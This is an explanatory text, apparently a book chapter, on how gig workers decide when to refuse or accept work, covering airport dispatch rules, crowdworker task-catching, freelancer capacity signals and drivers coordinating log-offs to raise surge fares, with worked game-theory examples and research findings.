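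Workers can let the platform know which jobs they won't do by setting a filter in advance or by refusing jobs as they are assigned, but refusing makes the rider or restaurant wait while the worker declines.

### Why an airport rider can be left without a car

The delay matters most in an airport queue, where one poor trip can pass through many hands. Suppose that good trips pay $60 and arrive every 10 minutes, while poor trips pay $20. Waiting costs a driver $0.50 a minute, which is what she could have earned elsewhere. The driver at the head of the queue waits 10 minutes on average for a good trip, so waiting is worth $55 to her. The driver in position *k* has to wait until *k* good trips have arrived:

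payoff from waiting = 60 − 0.50 × 10*k* = 60 − 5*k*

She refuses a poor trip as long as this payoff is more than $20, which is true for the first seven positions.

| Position in queue | Average wait for a good trip | Payoff from waiting | Response to a $20 trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min | $55 | Refuses |
| 4 | 40 min | $40 | Refuses |
| 7 | 70 min | $25 | Refuses |
| 8 | 80 min | $20 | Willing, since both choices pay the same |
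| 12 | 120 min | $0 | Accepts |

Suppose seven drivers refuse an unattractive trip that an eighth would accept. If each refusal takes 10 seconds, the request reaches the eighth driver after 70 seconds. If each driver instead lets a 15-second countdown run out, it takes 105 seconds. In both cases, a rider who gives up after a minute doesn't get a car, even though the eighth driver would have taken the trip.

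The bigger the gap between trips, the worse this gets. If good trips paid $100, the first 15 drivers would refuse the $20 trip.

The drivers don't do well either. If poor trips never reach anyone willing to take them, each arriving driver can only queue for a good one. Drivers keep joining until the queue is 12 long, when the time a newcomer expects to spend waiting is worth $60, the same as the trip. Each driver acts alone, unlike the DoorDash couriers who have tried to raise pay by declining low-paying orders together.

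### Changing who gets the offer first

Castro and colleagues worked out the general case and looked for a better order for making the offers. In their model, drivers and riders arrive at steady rates, and trips differ only in pay. Drivers all have the same waiting cost and know the length of the queue, their place in it and the details of each offer. They can refuse without penalty, leave, or rejoin at the back. Riders cancel after a fixed number of refusals.

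The researchers judged each rule by the trips completed per minute and by net revenue, which is what the trips pay minus the cost of drivers' time in the queue. In one of their examples, one rider a minute wants a trip worth $75 to the driver, six want trips worth $25 and three want trips worth $15. Eight drivers arrive every minute, their time is worth $20 an hour, and riders cancel after two refusals. If drivers took the best trips available as soon as they arrived, they would complete eight trips a minute, for a net revenue of $240 a minute.

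*Strict first-in, first-out dispatch* offers every trip to the driver at the head of the queue and then to each driver in turn. A driver will wait up to 150 minutes for a $75 trip rather than take a $25 one, so the first driver willing to take a $25 trip is in position 150. Riders give up before the offer reaches that driver. Drivers therefore complete only the $75 trips, and the queue grows to 225 drivers, when waiting costs as much as the trip pays.

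*Direct dispatch* skips the drivers who would refuse. It offers $25 trips from position 150 in the queue backward and $15 trips from position 360 backward. Drivers there accept to avoid the rest of the wait. All eight drivers a minute get a trip, and each ends up with $15 after waiting costs. The queue still costs $120 a minute in lost time, which halves the net revenue. Castro and colleagues proved that no rule can do better if drivers see the trip details and can refuse freely.

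They still rejected direct dispatch, because it seems unfair. At Chicago's Midway airport, a driver near the front of the queue would never get a trip back to the city centre, even if she wanted one, because those trips would go to drivers who arrived after her.

*Randomised first-in, first-out dispatch* offers each trip to a random driver in a group at the front of the queue. If that driver refuses, the trip goes to a random driver in a group further back, and so on. In one example, the first group is only the driver at the head of the queue, and the second is everyone from position 180 to 360. Nine trips a minute reach the 180 drivers in the second group, so each gets an offer about every 20 minutes. If one of them refuses a $15 trip, waiting for the next offer costs her about $6.67 in time. That offer pays $21.67 on average, which leaves her with the same $15 she would have earned by accepting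 the first trip.

Offering each trip to a random driver in the queue also discourages refusals, and it brings in as many trips. But earnings depend far more on luck, since a driver may wait for hours and get $15, or join the queue and get $75 at once.

| Rule | Trips per minute | Net revenue per minute | Average payoff per driver | Standard deviation of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict first-in, first-out | 1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
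| Direct dispatch | 8 | $120 | $15 | $0 |
| Random over the whole queue | 8 | $120 | $15 | about $22 |
| Randomised first-in, first-out | 8 | $120 | $15 | about $9 |

Castro and colleagues then simulated O'Hare airport, using fares from city records of 4.53 million trips between late 2018 and March 2020. They assumed 12 riders a minute, each willing to tolerate 12 refusals, or a wait of about two minutes. Under strict dispatch, completed trips soon stopped rising as more drivers arrived, and net revenue fell to zero. The randomised rule completed as many trips as if every driver had accepted every request. With ten drivers arriving a minute, strict dispatch caught up with the randomised rule only when riders would tolerate more than 100 refusals, or a wait of over fifteen minutes for a match.

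These are calculations that assume drivers respond perfectly to the rules, and no airport has tested them. The researchers left out the 42.6% of trips that had no recorded destination, many of which went outside the city. They expect that including the long, well-paid suburban trips would have made strict dispatch look worse. The simulation also ignores what a driver can earn after a drop-off, and real drivers differ in how much they mind waiting. One of the four researchers worked at Uber. No rule helps once more drivers arrive than there are riders, because some must leave empty and the others queue until the waiting cancels out the gain.

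Away from airports, where there is no line to rearrange, a platform can offer the same ride to several drivers at once. Ekbatani and colleagues simulated this with Lyft data from 25 minutes of a weekday afternoon in one US metropolitan area. When Lyft's software offered each ride to one driver at a time, riders waited about 43 seconds for a match. When it offered each ride to up to three drivers and gave it to the first to accept, riders waited about 39 seconds, and more of them got a ride. The researchers assumed that drivers would accept as often as before, which may not hold if drivers often accept a ride and lose it to someone faster.

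### Hiding trip details

Drivers can't refuse poor trips selectively if they can't see which ones are poor. Suppose a driver averages $20 an hour and gets a request from a rider 10 minutes away. Half the time, the trip takes 10 minutes and pays $5, or $15 an hour including the drive to the rider. Otherwise, it takes 20 minutes and pays $14, or $28 an hour. If she can see the details, she refuses the short trip. If she can't, she accepts every request, because they average $22.80 an hour.

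Hiding destinations from drivers helps riders on short trips and riders going to neighborhoods that some drivers avoid. Rosenblat and Stark accept that it can prevent this kind of discrimination, but point out that it can also lower drivers' pay. One driver they interviewed, who worked in New Jersey and New York, said he would refuse a mid-afternoon trip to JFK airport that paid $40 for three hours' work. He argued that independent contractors should be able to say no.

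Hiding trip details also works less well than the arithmetic suggests. Castro and colleagues cite evidence that experienced drivers call riders to ask where they are going, then cancel if they don't want the trip. The rider then loses more time than if the driver had refused immediately. Showing drivers more information also has side effects. In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) found some signs of strategic behavior after Lyft began to show drivers how it split each fare.

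### Punishing refusals

A platform can leave job details visible and penalize refusals, as the Providence airport queue does when drivers miss several requests in a row. Uber's *How airport trips work* describes a stricter rule, under which a driver loses her place in the queue after a single refusal.

In the worked example, this solves the rider's problem. Moving to position 12 would reduce the payoff of the driver at the head of the queue from $55 to nothing, so she takes the $20 trip. Drivers further back also gain, because the line moves.

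Limits on refusing trips hurt drivers who wait a long time and then get a poor one. DM News' *Uber Introduces New Queue System at Manchester Airport, Limiting Driver Offers* reported that some drivers waited up to five hours and then got jobs worth about £10, or £2 for each hour in the queue. Under the old rule, they could have held out for a better fare. At O'Hare, a driver who had to accept the first offer might wait two hours and get anything from $9 to over $60. Castro and colleagues expect such gambles to drive people off the platform over time.

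They also proved that a rule which sends drivers to the back of the queue for refusing trips cannot beat randomised dispatch on number of trips, revenue or drivers' total payoff. If the penalty works, the queue gets shorter, which weakens the penalty because a driver sent to the back then loses only a few minutes.

Penalties also apply regardless of why a worker refuses. Lee and colleagues interviewed women who, for safety, turned down men without profile pictures at night, and the app counted these refusals like any others.

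### Paying more for poor trips

The most direct remedy is to pay similar amounts for similar work, so that drivers gain nothing by holding out. In the worked example, the driver at the head of the queue will accept a poor trip that pays $5 less than a good one, because waiting for the good one costs her $5. If there are three poor trips for every good one, the platform now pays $120 for the four. For the same total, it could pay $33.75 for the good trip and $28.75 for each poor one, and every driver in the queue would accept any trip offered.

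Real fares are harder to change. Castro and colleagues argue that tripling the price of short trips from O'Hare would be a mistake, and that platforms can't cut long fares below their set rates per minute and mile. Uber's upfront fares went some way toward raising pay for short trips relative to long ones. A spokesperson told The Markup that drivers would earn less on longer trips but should earn more on shorter ones. Some drivers said they mostly earned less overall and that Uber seemed to take a larger cut.

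In *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services*, Nouli, Parmentier and Schiffer (2025) tested an algorithm that estimates how likely a worker is to accept each request at each price, then sets pay to maximize the platform's profit over time. In simulations built on real ride data, it beat simpler pay formulas by 8% when workers cared little about location and by 20% when they cared a lot. The researchers attribute most of this gain to avoiding overpayment.

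Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that some drivers worried Uber's algorithm would learn the lowest fare they would accept. A platform that maximises profit will use predictions of what drivers will accept both to raise the pay for trips nobody wants and to cut the pay for trips somebody would take anyway. If the algorithm treats each acceptance as a sign that the pay was high enough, drivers have a further reason to refuse low-paid trips.

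When drivers can set their own prices, riders can become the ones who refuse. In California, Uber for a time let drivers charge a multiple of the standard fare. When it withdrew the option, Uber said that 80% of riders matched with a driver who charged more than the standard fare had declined the ride and not requested another.

Some platforms compensate drivers for low-paying trips with a better place in the queue instead of money. After a trip of 12 kilometres or less, the Chinese ride company DiDi puts a driver into a priority queue if she returns to the airport within 12 hours. In Hong Kong, Uber returns drivers to the front of the queue after a short trip near the airport. In the worked example, the driver at the head of the queue could earn $20 on a short trip and return to a place worth $55. If the round trip took 30 minutes, it would cost her $15 of time and leave her with $60, $5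 more than if she refused. The drivers behind her lose out, since each returning driver moves them back a place.

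## How do crowdworkers and online freelancers manage their availability?

Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, have to claim each task from a shared list before someone else does. A driver in an airport queue can refuse a trip and wait for the app to send another, but a crowdworker who checks the list ten minutes late may miss tasks without ever knowing they were posted.

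### Catching tasks

Clients post tasks whenever they need them done, and these sites usually have more workers than tasks. According to Lascău and colleagues, this oversupply is the main reason workers can't predict when they will find work. The better-paid tasks go to the fastest and most alert workers. Clients benefit from having workers on standby because they can recruit them faster. Researchers have recruited crowdworkers in about 2 minutes by posting a task when they needed workers, and within 2 seconds by keeping a pool of workers waiting.

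Many workers use software to find and claim tasks. Some tools sound an alert when a new task appears. Others, including task-catching scripts, automatically claim tasks that meet conditions the worker has set. Lascău and colleagues recorded the screens of 12 US workers for about 90 minutes each and found that they used about three such tools apiece. One worker set a tool to look only for tasks that paid more than $1.99.

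The 12 workers claimed 110 tasks, submitted 64, and returned the other 46. They often claimed a task before deciding whether it was worth doing. Nobody else can do a claimed task until the worker returns it or its time limit runs out, whereas a refused ride request moves on to the next driver.

Workers with at most one task in their queue caught a new one about every 17 minutes and filled the gaps by browsing the web or watching television with the task list still open. Those with six or more tasks queued caught one about every 3 minutes and took no breaks.

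Scripts give a worker an advantage only while others lack them. Suppose 50 workers each want one of the 20 good tasks in a batch. Each has a 40% chance if they all watch the list by hand, and the same chance if they all use scripts. But a worker who goes back to watching by hand while the other 49 keep their scripts has almost no chance. Nobody gains by giving up the script alone, so everyone using scripts is a Nash equilibrium, as in the airport queue.

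Lascău and colleagues report that unpaid waiting and searching took up 17% of the recorded time. But their averages of about 13 minutes of waiting and 16 minutes of searching add up to almost a third of a 90-minute session, so the 17% figure is hard to rely on.

### Planned shifts and actual shifts

The time diaries give clearer evidence. Eighteen US workers marked the hours they planned to work over the coming week, then wrote down what they did every ten minutes for one whole day.

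| Average for the day | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8:06 a.m. | 8:21 a.m. |
| Finish | 6:23 p.m. | 7:00 p.m. |
| Total time worked | 8 h 17 min | 6 h 13 min |
| Separate periods of work | 3 | 6 |
| Length of each period | 3 h 22 min | 1 h 24 min |

The average day spanned more than ten and a half hours and included just over six hours of work. Unpaid waiting and searching took up 1 hour 23 minutes of that work, leaving less than five hours for paid tasks. One worker planned to work in two blocks, from 8:30 to 1:00 and from 2:00 to 5:30, but ended up working in five, the shortest of which lasted ten minutes.

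The diaries don't show that a shortage of tasks caused every gap, and some may have been lunch or errands. But the workers started and finished at roughly the times they had planned, and the researchers conclude that the workers wanted to work a shift but couldn't get enough tasks to fill it.

Crowdworkers can choose their hours, which matters most to people who can't travel to a workplace or work standard hours. The diarists chose a fairly conventional working day but couldn't control which hours would bring paid work. In earlier interviews summarised by Lascău and colleagues, full-time crowdworkers said they interrupted family time or rest when an alert sounded, and some avoided breaks for fear of missing a good task. Some also enjoyed unexpectedly finding a good task outside working hours.

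The pressure to stay on call probably depends on how much a worker needs the money. The researchers deliberately recruited diarists who earned over half their income from crowdwork, and the average share was 90%. An earlier study of a wider group, by Toxtli and others, found that the median worker spent 11 minutes a day watching clients, searching and managing queued tasks. The mean was 28 minutes because a few workers spent far longer.

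### How Prolific limits who can take part

Researchers recruit participants on the website Prolific, where they post surveys and experiments with a set payment for each. Workers choose among the studies they are eligible for. Researchers filter people by characteristics such as age, gender, education and employment, so two workers who log on at the same moment may see different studies.

Each study also needs only a certain number of people. Adamo and Cantarella (2026) recruited 1,632 workers in Great Britain for *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, usually collecting responses in batches of about 50 on Mondays and Tuesdays between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. An eligible worker who checked the site only in the evening would probably have missed the study.

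The participants said they had expected to complete about 19 studies and earn about £31 in their most recent working week on the site. On average they completed 14 and earned £24. They may have found too few studies or been too optimistic. Almost 80% had another job, so most depended on the site much less than the Mechanical Turk diarists depended on theirs.

### The same workers in an experiment and in an ordinary week

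Adamo and Cantarella studied whether people respond to pay in an experiment as they do in their normal work. Most studies of labour supply observe only one of these settings. Workers on Prolific take part in experiments for a living, so the researchers could compare the same people's choices in both.

In the experiment, workers had to find and click every copy of a particular emoji in a grid. They earned the same amount for each correct grid, but the grids grew from 9 emojis in the first to 49 in the ninth. Workers had six seconds plus one second per emoji to complete each grid, and they could quit at any time. Each worker did three rounds at different rates of pay.

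Before the experiment, workers stated how much they would like to earn for five minutes' work. One round paid roughly that rate, and the other two paid 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% above or below it. The researchers also tried to shift workers' expectations by showing each worker a randomly chosen benchmark of £0.50, £0.75 or £1 for five minutes.

Suppose a worker asks for 90p, which is about 10p a grid, and will work for anything above £6.50 an hour.

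| Grid | Time allowed | Hourly rate at 10p a grid | Hourly rate at 12p a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (9 emojis) | 15 sec | £24.00 | £28.80 |
| 9th (49 emojis) | 55 sec | £6.55 | £7.85 |
| 10th (56 emojis) | 62 sec | £5.81 | £6.97 |
| 11th (64 emojis) | 70 sec | £5.14 | £6.17 |

At 10p she stops after nine grids, or just under five minutes. At 12p she does a tenth grid and stops after almost six minutes. The 20% rise in pay leads her to work 21% longer, so her elasticity is just over 1.

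The researchers also studied the same workers' normal week, asking how many hours they had worked, what they had expected to earn, and what they had actually earned according to Prolific's records. Errors in reported hours bias the estimates, as in the taxi studies. Without a correction, higher expected pay seemed to reduce hours, with an elasticity of −0.71. The researchers therefore estimated pay without relying on reported hours. One method used the hours in the week that the worker's phone had not logged as social media use. With corrections of this kind, the elasticity was positive.

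They estimated two elasticities in each setting. One measures how workers responded to the pay they expected, and the other measures how they responded when pay turned out higher or lower than expected.

| Elasticity | In the experiment | In the working week |
|---|---|---|
| Response to expected pay | about 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| Response to a surprise in pay | about 1.15 | 0.29 to 0.40 |

Workers who expected 10% more pay worked 8% to 10% longer in both the experiment and the normal week. When a 10% rise came as a surprise, they worked over 11% longer in the experiment but only 3% to 4% longer in the normal week. The standard model predicts a bigger response to surprise raises, which are usually temporary, than to expected ones.

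Adamo and Cantarella attribute the gap to attention. During the experiment, the screen always showed the pay per grid and the total earned so far. In a normal week, workers have to add up many small payments to see whether they are earning more or less than usual, and many don't.

To test this, the researchers compared what each worker remembered earning with Prolific's records. Among workers who remembered exactly, the estimated response to surprises in the normal week was 0.89 to 1.00, statistically indistinguishable from their response in the experiment. Workers who remembered less accurately responded less in the normal week. Memory made no difference in the experiment, which didn't require workers to remember anything. The researchers also used an algorithm to search 120 other possible influences on the elasticities, and only the error in remembered earnings was selected as affecting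 the response to surprises. Having a weekly earnings target, the habit central to the taxi dispute, made no difference either.

This is good evidence that inattention is the cause, but it isn't proof. The researchers didn't vary how closely workers watched their earnings, and workers who keep track may differ in other ways. A limited supply of studies might also weaken the response, since workers who notice a good week can't take studies that aren't available. But a shortage should affect careful workers too, and their response was close to normal.

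In the experiment, workers cut their time about twice as sharply when pay was below their expectations as they extended it when pay was above. In the normal week, they barely reacted to disappointing pay. A site could therefore lower pay for a while and lose fewer working hours than if all workers kept track of their pay.

### What a low elasticity says about strategy

Estimates for Mechanical Turk are much lower. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, used records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 to see whether better-paid batches disappeared from the list sooner. They used machine learning to compare batches with similar descriptions, sizes and time limits, because an attractive task fills quickly whatever it pays. They estimated an elasticity of about 0.08, which means a batch that takes ten hours to fill at $1 a task would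 fill only about five minutes sooner at $1.10.

They checked this against five earlier experiments that varied pay at random. In three of them, workers who came across a task while browsing as usual were shown different rewards for it, and the combined elasticity was 0.06. In the other two, workers who had already finished a task could do more for a bonus, and the elasticities were between 0.1 and 0.5. The precision-weighted average across all five was 0.14.

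These figures are compatible with the Prolific results because they measure different things. Adamo and Cantarella measured how a person's hours change with her pay. Dube and colleagues measured how many workers one client attracts by paying more. A worker could work many more hours in a well-paid week and still care little whether a task pays $1 or $1.10.

Slightly higher pay does not draw many more workers to a task, even on a site with thousands of tasks a click apart. Dube and colleagues suggest this is because workers have strong personal preferences among tasks, or because comparing tasks takes too much effort. Either would let clients pay less than they would have to if workers switched easily.

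A low labor supply elasticity suggests that a worker who avoids poor tasks puts little pressure on the client, who will probably fill the places anyway. But workers can still choose their availability strategically, for example by logging on at 9 a.m. because a favorite client posts then, or by leaving a queue half empty in case something better appears. These habits wouldn't necessarily make a batch fill faster when it pays 10% more, so a low elasticity doesn't rule them out.

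The model in Dube and colleagues' *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* assumes that workers are "myopic". Each one compares a task's pay with the least she would accept, without considering what might come next. The method therefore can't distinguish a worker who skips a fair task to keep watching for a better one from a worker who finds the task dull.

The records may also leave out the tasks that workers compete for hardest. From May 2016, the software that collected the records checked the site every 30 minutes, and later every 10, so it could miss batches that were posted and filled between checks. This probably doesn't explain the low estimate, because the older data gave an elasticity of only 0.04, and they came from software that looked for new batches every six minutes and then checked them every minute.

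### Why clients chase busy freelancers

Freelancers, who apply for larger projects such as programming or design, also benefit from watching the listings. In a talk on his research into one large marketplace, Horton reported that jobs receive nearly all their applications very quickly and that the chance of being hired falls steadily as a job gets older. Stanton and Thomas likewise found that clients favor early applicants.

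Clients can also invite freelancers to apply. Horton (2019), in *Buyer uncertainty about seller capacity*, found that clients often pursue workers who have little time for another project. Those workers are more likely to refuse, and the job is then less likely to be filled.

Busy freelancers are often busy because they are good, and clients can see signs of their quality but not how full their week is. Horton compared each worker's responses to invitations at different times and found that workers accepted a smaller share when they were working more hours, and also when they were receiving more invitations. Popular workers being choosier by nature therefore can't explain all the refusals.

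Horton used time zones to test whether refusals cause jobs to go unfilled. An invitation sent from Miami at 10:38 a.m. arrives at 7:38 p.m. in Lahore and 10:38 p.m. in Manila. A worker in Lahore is more likely to be online than one in Manila, and so more likely to accept, for reasons unrelated to the job. The estimate was imprecise, but it supported the conclusion that a refusal makes a hire less likely. Clients recruited more after a refusal, but not enough to make up for it.

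Freelancers have little reason to correct a client who wrongly thinks they are available. They lose nothing by refusing an invitation, and they can use one client's offer to negotiate with another. If they admit that their schedule is full, they give up these options and get nothing in return.

### Free and paid signals of capacity

To help, the marketplace let freelancers state their capacity on their profiles as more than 30 hours a week, less than 30 hours, or "as needed". This worked well at first. Horton found that when workers signalled high capacity, they received more invitations, refused a smaller share of them, asked for lower prices and were more likely to be hired. He roughly estimated that the feature could raise the total gains from trade on the marketplace by up to 6%.

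The signal later lost most of its meaning. *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) studied the same feature years afterwards.

| Stated capacity | Share of workers when the feature began | Share of workers later | Share of invitations accepted later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 hours a week | 45% | 88.6% | 37.9% |
| Less than 30 hours a week | 33% | 4.2% | 25.2% |
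| As needed | 22% | 7.3% | 37.8% |

Almost all workers now claimed to be free for full-time work, but these workers accepted invitations no more often than those who said "as needed". The share of workers who changed their status in a given month fell from about 4.5% to 0.6%. Some probably set their status once and forgot about it. But workers who expect clients to prefer people with plenty of time also have a good reason to overstate their capacity, unlike the simulated contractors who declared half loads to avoid burnout.

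The marketplace then tried charging for the signal. From July to October 2021, freelancers in certain technical fields could pay 30 cents a week for an "available now" badge, which did not move them up the search results. Only a random half of about 84,000 clients could see the badges.

Clients who saw the badges sent about 8% more invitations per project and signed 2.6% more contracts. Invitations to freelancers without badges did not fall, so freelancers with badges did not gain work by taking it from the others.

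Such a small fee can work because an invitation is worth more to someone who has time to accept it. Filippas and colleagues estimated that a badge brought about 0.04 extra invitations a day, or roughly one every 25 days, which works out to about $1.07 per extra invitation. A freelancer who accepts half of her invitations therefore pays about $2 for each one she uses, while a fully booked freelancer who accepts one in ten pays almost $11.

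The freelancers who rented badges were busier than those who didn't. In the three months before the trial, they had signed more contracts and received about 50% more invitations, yet they accepted 53% of them, compared with 44% for the others. This doesn't necessarily contradict Horton's finding that workers accept invitations less often when they are busy, because he compared the same person in busy and quiet weeks, while the badge figures compare different people, some of whom can handle more work. An algorithm that steered clients toward the freelancers with the fewest current projects would therefore have sent many invitations to people less likely to accept them.

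The badge still seemed to work two years later, when freelancers in every field could rent it. Workers received over 50% more invitations on days when they had a badge than on days when they didn't. But those days were not randomly assigned, and freelancers may be more likely to rent a badge just after improving their profiles, which could itself bring in more invitations.

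## When does it pay drivers to go offline together?

A driver who logs off alone barely changes the number of cars online, so she has almost no effect on the fare. If a hundred drivers log off together, the surge-pricing software can register a shortage even when the parking lot is full, because it counts only drivers whose apps are on. The fare rises, the drivers log back on, and they earn more for trips they would have made anyway.

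Going offline together can fail because any driver who stays online gets higher fares without competition, so each driver has a reason to keep working while the others wait. Riders may also find another way home. Two groups of researchers have modelled the tactic, and they disagree about whether drivers gain from it.

### Reagan National and the driver forums

The best-known case comes from Reagan National Airport, near Washington, DC. In May 2019, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* described a lot where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush, sometimes for hours. Several times a night they all turned off their apps for a minute or two and turned them back on when the fare was high enough.

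In *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019), one driver said that drivers knew when planes landed and switched off their apps five minutes before. The surge would reach $10 or $12, and sometimes $19. The drivers said they did this because their pay no longer covered their expenses. Lyft replied that most of its drivers earned about $20 an hour and that it could remove people for fraudulent behaviour. Uber said the practice was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it.

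The drivers' account is good evidence that they logged off, but weaker evidence that the log-offs caused the whole surge, because passengers from an arriving plane would have raised demand a few minutes later even if every driver had stayed online.

For years, drivers had discussed going offline together. Möhlmann and Zalmanson interviewed Uber drivers and read their forum posts for *Hands on the Wheel* (2017), a study of how drivers cope with being managed by software. They found that drivers guess at the rules, resist them, switch to other apps and game the system. The interviews took place in London and New York, and the 1,012 posts came from the forum UberPeople, according to the University of Warwick, where Möhlmann worked. In one forum exchange, a driver told the others to stay logged off until the surge. Another warned that Uber would notice, and the first replied that Uber already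 knew, because it happened every week.

Most of the drivers in the study also used rival apps such as Lyft, Juno and Gett, and took whichever ride came first. They could therefore log off one app and keep working on another, so they would lose less income by joining in.

Forum posts show that drivers proposed log-offs, but they don't show that enough drivers joined to affect fares. *Your Private Driver*, a commentary published soon after the study, argued that such plans had never become "more than just talk". Zalmanson told ABC News only that his team had found some attempts. He added that only Uber could tell with near certainty which surges drivers had caused.

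### A game with two drivers

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, reduced the problem to two drivers who wait at the same place. They compete for *D* customers, where *D* is an average between one and two. The fare depends on *S*, the number of drivers online:

fare = base fare + maximum surge × (*D* − *S*) / *D*, when *S* is less than *D*

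If there are at least as many drivers online as customers, the fare is just the base fare. Each driver chooses to stay online or to go offline briefly and come back. The model assumes that a returning driver can accept a customer before the software lowers the fare again. That leaves three possible outcomes:

- If both stay online, each earns the base fare with probability *D*/2.
- If one goes offline, the driver who stayed gets a customer for certain at a somewhat higher fare. The other comes back to whatever demand is left and gets a customer with probability *D* − 1.
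- If both go offline, the fare reaches its maximum, and each gets a customer with probability *D*/2.

Suppose the base fare is $10, there are 1.5 customers on average and the maximum surge is $3. With one driver offline, the surge is $3 × 0.5/1.5 = $1, so the fare is $11. With both offline, the fare is $13. The table shows what one driver can expect to earn.

| Her choice | Other driver stays online | Other driver goes offline |
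|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $7.50 | $11.00 |
| Go offline | $5.50 | $9.75 |

Each of the two drivers earns more by staying online, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay online and earn $7.50 each, although they would earn $9.75 each if they went offline together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than cooperation would. A promise to log off doesn't help, because each driver gains by breaking it.

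If the maximum surge is $9, the fare is $13 with one driver offline and $19 with both offline.

| Her choice | Other driver stays online | Other driver goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $7.50 | $13.00 |
| Go offline | $6.50 | $14.25 |

Her best choice is now to do what the other driver does. Both staying online is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going offline. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Going offline pays more if both drivers do it, but she loses a dollar if she does it alone. Logging off is her better choice if she thinks the other driver is more than 44% likely to do the same.

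In a stag hunt, anything that makes drivers more confident that others will log off can lead them to go offline together. Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022), in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms*, quote a driver at Los Angeles airport who wanted people to take turns at the entrance with a big sign telling other drivers to stay logged off until the surge reached 2.5 times the normal fare. Such a sign could work in the $9 game, but in the $3 game a driver who expected the others to follow it would still earn more by staying online.

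Higher demand removes the risk. With 1.9 customers and a maximum surge of $9, the fare is about $14.26 with one driver offline and $19 with both offline.

| Her choice | Other driver stays online | Other driver goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $9.50 | $14.26 |
| Go offline | $12.84 | $18.05 |

Each driver now does best by going offline, whatever the other does. There are nearly enough customers for both, so a driver who comes back second still gets one nine times out of ten. Two drivers who had never spoken would both log off, so when many drivers log off at once, they may not have planned it.

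### When riders walk away from high fares

In the three games, riders pay whatever the app charges. This may be roughly true of business travellers whose employers pay, but other riders will take a taxi or a train. Schröder and colleagues therefore let demand fall linearly as the fare rises above the base fare. In their most price-sensitive case, each extra dollar on a $10 fare would deter 3% of riders.

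With 1.9 customers and a $9 maximum surge, the payoffs change to:

| Her choice | Other driver stays online | Other driver goes offline |
|---|---|---|
| Stay online | $9.50 | $14.26 |
| Go offline | $9.37 | $13.18 |

The driver who stays online still gets a customer, so her pay doesn't change. Drivers who return later earn less because some of the remaining riders have gone. Staying online now pays more whatever the other driver does, though only by 13 cents when the other driver is online, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The stag hunt with 1.5 customers also becomes a prisoner's dilemma, since going offline together now brings $10.40 and staying online while the other leaves still brings $13.

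A platform or a city might respond by capping the surge. Uber did so at Reagan National after the news reports, but short, regular surges continued there, each peaking at the same level. Schröder and colleagues argue that a cap is ineffective, and that it can backfire when riders are sensitive to price. Suppose there are two customers for two drivers, and each extra dollar again puts off 3% of riders.

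| Maximum surge | If the other driver is online: stay / leave | If the other driver is offline: stay / leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $10.00 / $10.59 | $14.50 / $13.87 | One driver goes offline |
| $3 | $10.00 / $10.47 | $11.50 / $11.83 | Both go offline |

With the higher maximum price, if both drivers log off, so many riders leave that one driver would do better to stay online. The cap keeps those riders, so both drivers can safely log off. The researchers suggest making the tactic less profitable instead, by offering shared rides, which reduce the number of cars riders need, or better public transport, which gives riders an alternative.

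### A lot with 160 drivers

A single driver has less influence on the fare in a bigger group. In the model, when there are as many riders as drivers, logging off alone can pay only in groups up to a certain size. With a $10 base fare, a $9 maximum surge and 3% of riders lost per dollar, that limit is two drivers. In a lot as big as Reagan National's, drivers can gain only if many of them leave together.

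Schröder and colleagues simulated an airport lot with 160 drivers, using figures loosely based on Reagan National. Two riders a minute check the price, each round trip takes about 30 minutes, and the base fare is $16. If all the drivers stay online, about 100 are idle at any time. Drivers then wait 50 minutes between trips and average $12 an hour.

The surge begins only when fewer than 60 idle drivers are online, so the first 40 to log off do not raise the fare. As a group, the drivers do best when 91 of them are offline. The fare then rises to about $27, the number of rides falls from 120 an hour to about 85, and average earnings rise by a fifth to $14.39 an hour.

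That average combines the 69 drivers who stay online and earn about $33 an hour with the 91 who go offline to make this possible and earn nothing. To share the gain, the simulated drivers take turns going offline, each only once between trips and for at most 20 minutes. The researchers built this cooperation into the simulation, which produced short, repeated surges like those on Uber. In this version, the fare also drops as soon as drivers come back, so drivers profit only when others log off. The simulation shows how much an organised group could gain, but not how it would deal with drivers who never take a turn.

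### What the prices at 137 locations show

Outsiders can see prices but not how many drivers are online. Schröder and colleagues collected about 28 million Uber price estimates between 31 May and 25 June 2019, for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Of these routes, 63 started at airports, 39 elsewhere in cities, 23 at convention centres and 12 at train stations.

Traffic easily explained the long surges at Reagan National during the morning and evening rush, since trips take longer and fewer drivers are free. But on the evening of 4 June, after traffic had cleared, surges of about 20 minutes kept recurring until around 3 a.m., each peaking near $10. The researchers compared them with the number of seats on arriving planes and found only a weak correlation, at most 0.31 for that evening. Taxi records from 2017 showed no rises and falls in demand on that timescale either, and Uber's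 premium service, Black, had almost no surges that day. This suggests that the number of available drivers was changing, as the drivers had told WJLA. However, seats are only a rough guide to demand, because some passengers are changing planes and others take the train.

To look for the same pattern elsewhere, the researchers divided each fare by the base cost of the trip at that moment and measured how much this ratio changed from one minute to the next. If the base cost is $16 and the fare rises from $16 to $17.60, the ratio rises by 0.10.

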